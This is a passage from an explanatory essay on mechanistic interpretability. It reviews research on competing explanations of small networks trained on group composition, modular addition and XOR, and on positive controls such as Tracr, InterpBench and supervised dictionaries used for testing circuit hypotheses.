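Across 100 networks trained on S₅, the ρ-set account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% and the coset account guaranteed 0%, while the true average was 100%. The ρ-set guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 55 networks fitted their account, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. In the rest, either the neurons didn't all use the same line or some pairs of points were missing.

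Wu and colleagues calculated the 91.7% only for networks whose weights already fitted, so it is less impressive than it looks. The failures may be more useful. All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams reported, so a researcher who had checked only for those would have explained all 100 the same way and been wrong about nearly half.

A guarantee of 0% suggests that the coset account is incomplete but doesn't refute it, because the calculation assumes the worst about everything an account leaves open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic. They also couldn't get a useful guarantee from the representation algorithm, since Chughtai and colleagues hadn't specified how ReLU neurons would multiply matrices.

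*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why representations turn up so reliably. It studies two-layer networks that square their neurons' inputs instead of using ReLU and that train on every pair of group elements. It proves that, for any finite group, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). The neuron's weights also take a simple form that Wu and colleagues had observed in ReLU networks. If training produces these representations anyway, finding one in such a network is weak evidence about which algorithm uses it.

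The theorem doesn't explain why neurons follow cosets. A neuron of this form does so only if its weights point in a direction that some subgroup leaves unchanged, just as a reflection through one corner of a triangle leaves that corner in place. Something else, perhaps the ReLU, must make those directions more likely.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, had a cleaner way to separate two algorithms. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm adds the angles, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers and finds out which slice of the circle it is in. With w as the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores for an answer c are

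clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas normally give the right answer the highest score, but the pizza score shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is in no slice. The pizza score is then zero for every answer, and a network needs other circles with different spacings to solve 1 + 7.

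Zhong and colleagues compared the pizza and clock formulas with the outputs of a network whose attention was fixed, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the clock formula about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, researchers could easily have mistaken 75% for a good match with a known algorithm.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these are two separate algorithms. They examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same filled disc, and the neurons were most active when a was close to b, which was supposed to distinguish the pizza from the clock. They conclude that the networks use the same algorithm and that the clock doesn't occur naturally.

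The evidence about the first layer is strong, but the outputs also need explaining. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the right answer's score depends on a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85, so the dependence was much stronger in the pizza network. The networks could share a first step and then process its result differently. Whether they use one algorithm or two would then depend on how detailed the description is.

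*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes a common algorithm. In a pizza network, it reports neurons that respond strongly to a number a and also to a + 4 and a − 4. Such evenly spaced numbers would form a coset if the spacing divided 59 exactly, but 59 is prime, so the paper calls them approximate cosets. A defender of the coset account could argue that the networks for addition modulo 53 also use approximate cosets, and that this is why they responded to Stander and colleagues' changes in the same way. That argument might support a looser version of the account, but those changes still wouldn't be evidence for exact cosets in S₅.

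### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

In these disputes, researchers compared two or three algorithms that someone had thought of. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, instead studied networks small enough that they could search exhaustively for explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logical steps can be combined in several ways to compute XOR. For instance, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether either input is 1 while the other is 0.

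They searched for explanations in both directions. Starting from the network, they tried every subset of its connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Researchers started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behave like each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test each match, they replaced the neurons' values with values from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even these interventions didn't single out one algorithm.

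The totals exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection, and so do two copies of the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so an interpretation has few chances to fail. But the problem persisted in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced both numbers, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

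They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This shows that ambiguity can occur with realistic inputs, but because those layers have only three neurons each, it doesn't show how common ambiguity is in large networks.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network's behaviour on familiar inputs can use any explanation that works. The claim that a network uses a particular algorithm is harder to defend when a rival passes the same tests. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Wu and colleagues' guarantee has a similar effect, because any weights that an explanation fails to describe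 increase the possible error in step 3.

### Circuits with a known answer

Researchers can also check their methods on a network whose mechanism they chose themselves. Tracr is a program that converts a short piece of code into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known from the start. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used two Tracr networks as positive controls for three statistical tests:

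- Equivalence: the circuit alone does the task as well as the whole network, so that each beats the other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the performance of the original network.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than a connection from a randomly added path.

They applied the tests to the two Tracr circuits and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained language models:

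| Circuit | Task | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two circuits) | Reverse a sequence; calculate how often a symbol occurs | 3 of 3 each |
| Induction | Continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text | 2 of 3 |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in a code comment | 1 of 3 |
| Indirect object identification | Complete "John gave an apple to" with the other person's name | 0 of 3 |
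| Greater-than | Give a war an end year later than its start year | 0 of 3 |

The two circuits that failed every test, both from GPT-2 small, still reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either less faithful to the model.

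A pass means only that the test found no fault, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss faults. The tests also check which components do the task, not how they do it. If two algorithms could run on the same components, as the representation and coset algorithms supposedly do, a circuit could pass all three tests whichever one it used.

The perfect results on Tracr networks may not carry over to trained ones. A compiled network contains only the components required to run its program, while trained networks are often redundant, so a correct circuit could fail the independence test because of a backup component. The GPT-2 circuits may therefore have failed either because they were wrong or because GPT-2 has redundant components.

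The test networks in InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) are closer to ordinary models because they learn their weights by training. The training forces them to follow a chosen circuit and stops other components from affecting the output, so the correct answer is known, but backup mechanisms are ruled out. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but one that succeeds still has to be tested on networks with several overlapping mechanisms.

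Makelov, Lange and Nanda (ICLR 2025) studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where earlier research had suggested which properties of a sentence matter, such as the names and their order. They built a supervised dictionary, a set of features made from labels for those properties, and compared it with SAEs. The supervised features described the model's activations well and could be used to change its answers predictably. The SAEs also found interpretable features for the task, but these gave less control over the model. Slightly stronger properties hid some important ones, and the SAEs split some simple two-way distinctions over many features.

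The supervised dictionary is a useful positive control in a model that nobody designed. Its features could control the answers, so the SAEs' poorer results can't mean that control was impossible. But its labels came from one account of how the model does the task, and a different set of properties might work just as well.

### Finding a prediction on which the rivals differ

To distinguish between two mechanisms, a test needs a prediction that is likely to be true under one and unlikely under the other. Zhong and colleagues used such a prediction about how a − b affects the outputs. For a feature labelled "kinase", a similar test would be to check its response to STRADA, an inactive kinase-like protein. Checking its response to ordinary kinases, even a thousand of them, would not distinguish between the mechanisms.

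To get such a prediction, researchers have to describe each rival precisely enough to calculate what it would do. The coset algorithm did not specify the neurons' numbers, and the representation algorithm did not specify the multiplication, so each could fit results that a more exact version might have failed to predict. The researchers should then run the test on networks built to use each mechanism. A test that can't distinguish these networks won't distinguish trained ones either. Wu and colleagues' networks for addition modulo 53 served this purpose for the coset algorithm, but only after Stander and colleagues had published their conclusion.

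A test between two accounts can also favour one when both are wrong. In 2023, even a perfect test between representations and cosets couldn't have favoured the ρ-set account, because nobody had proposed it. Researchers therefore also need to report how much of the network's behaviour the better account leaves unexplained, and whether the remainder has a pattern. The pizza formula left about 1% of the variation in one network's outputs unexplained. The traces left 15% unexplained, which is enough to hide a difference between mechanisms.
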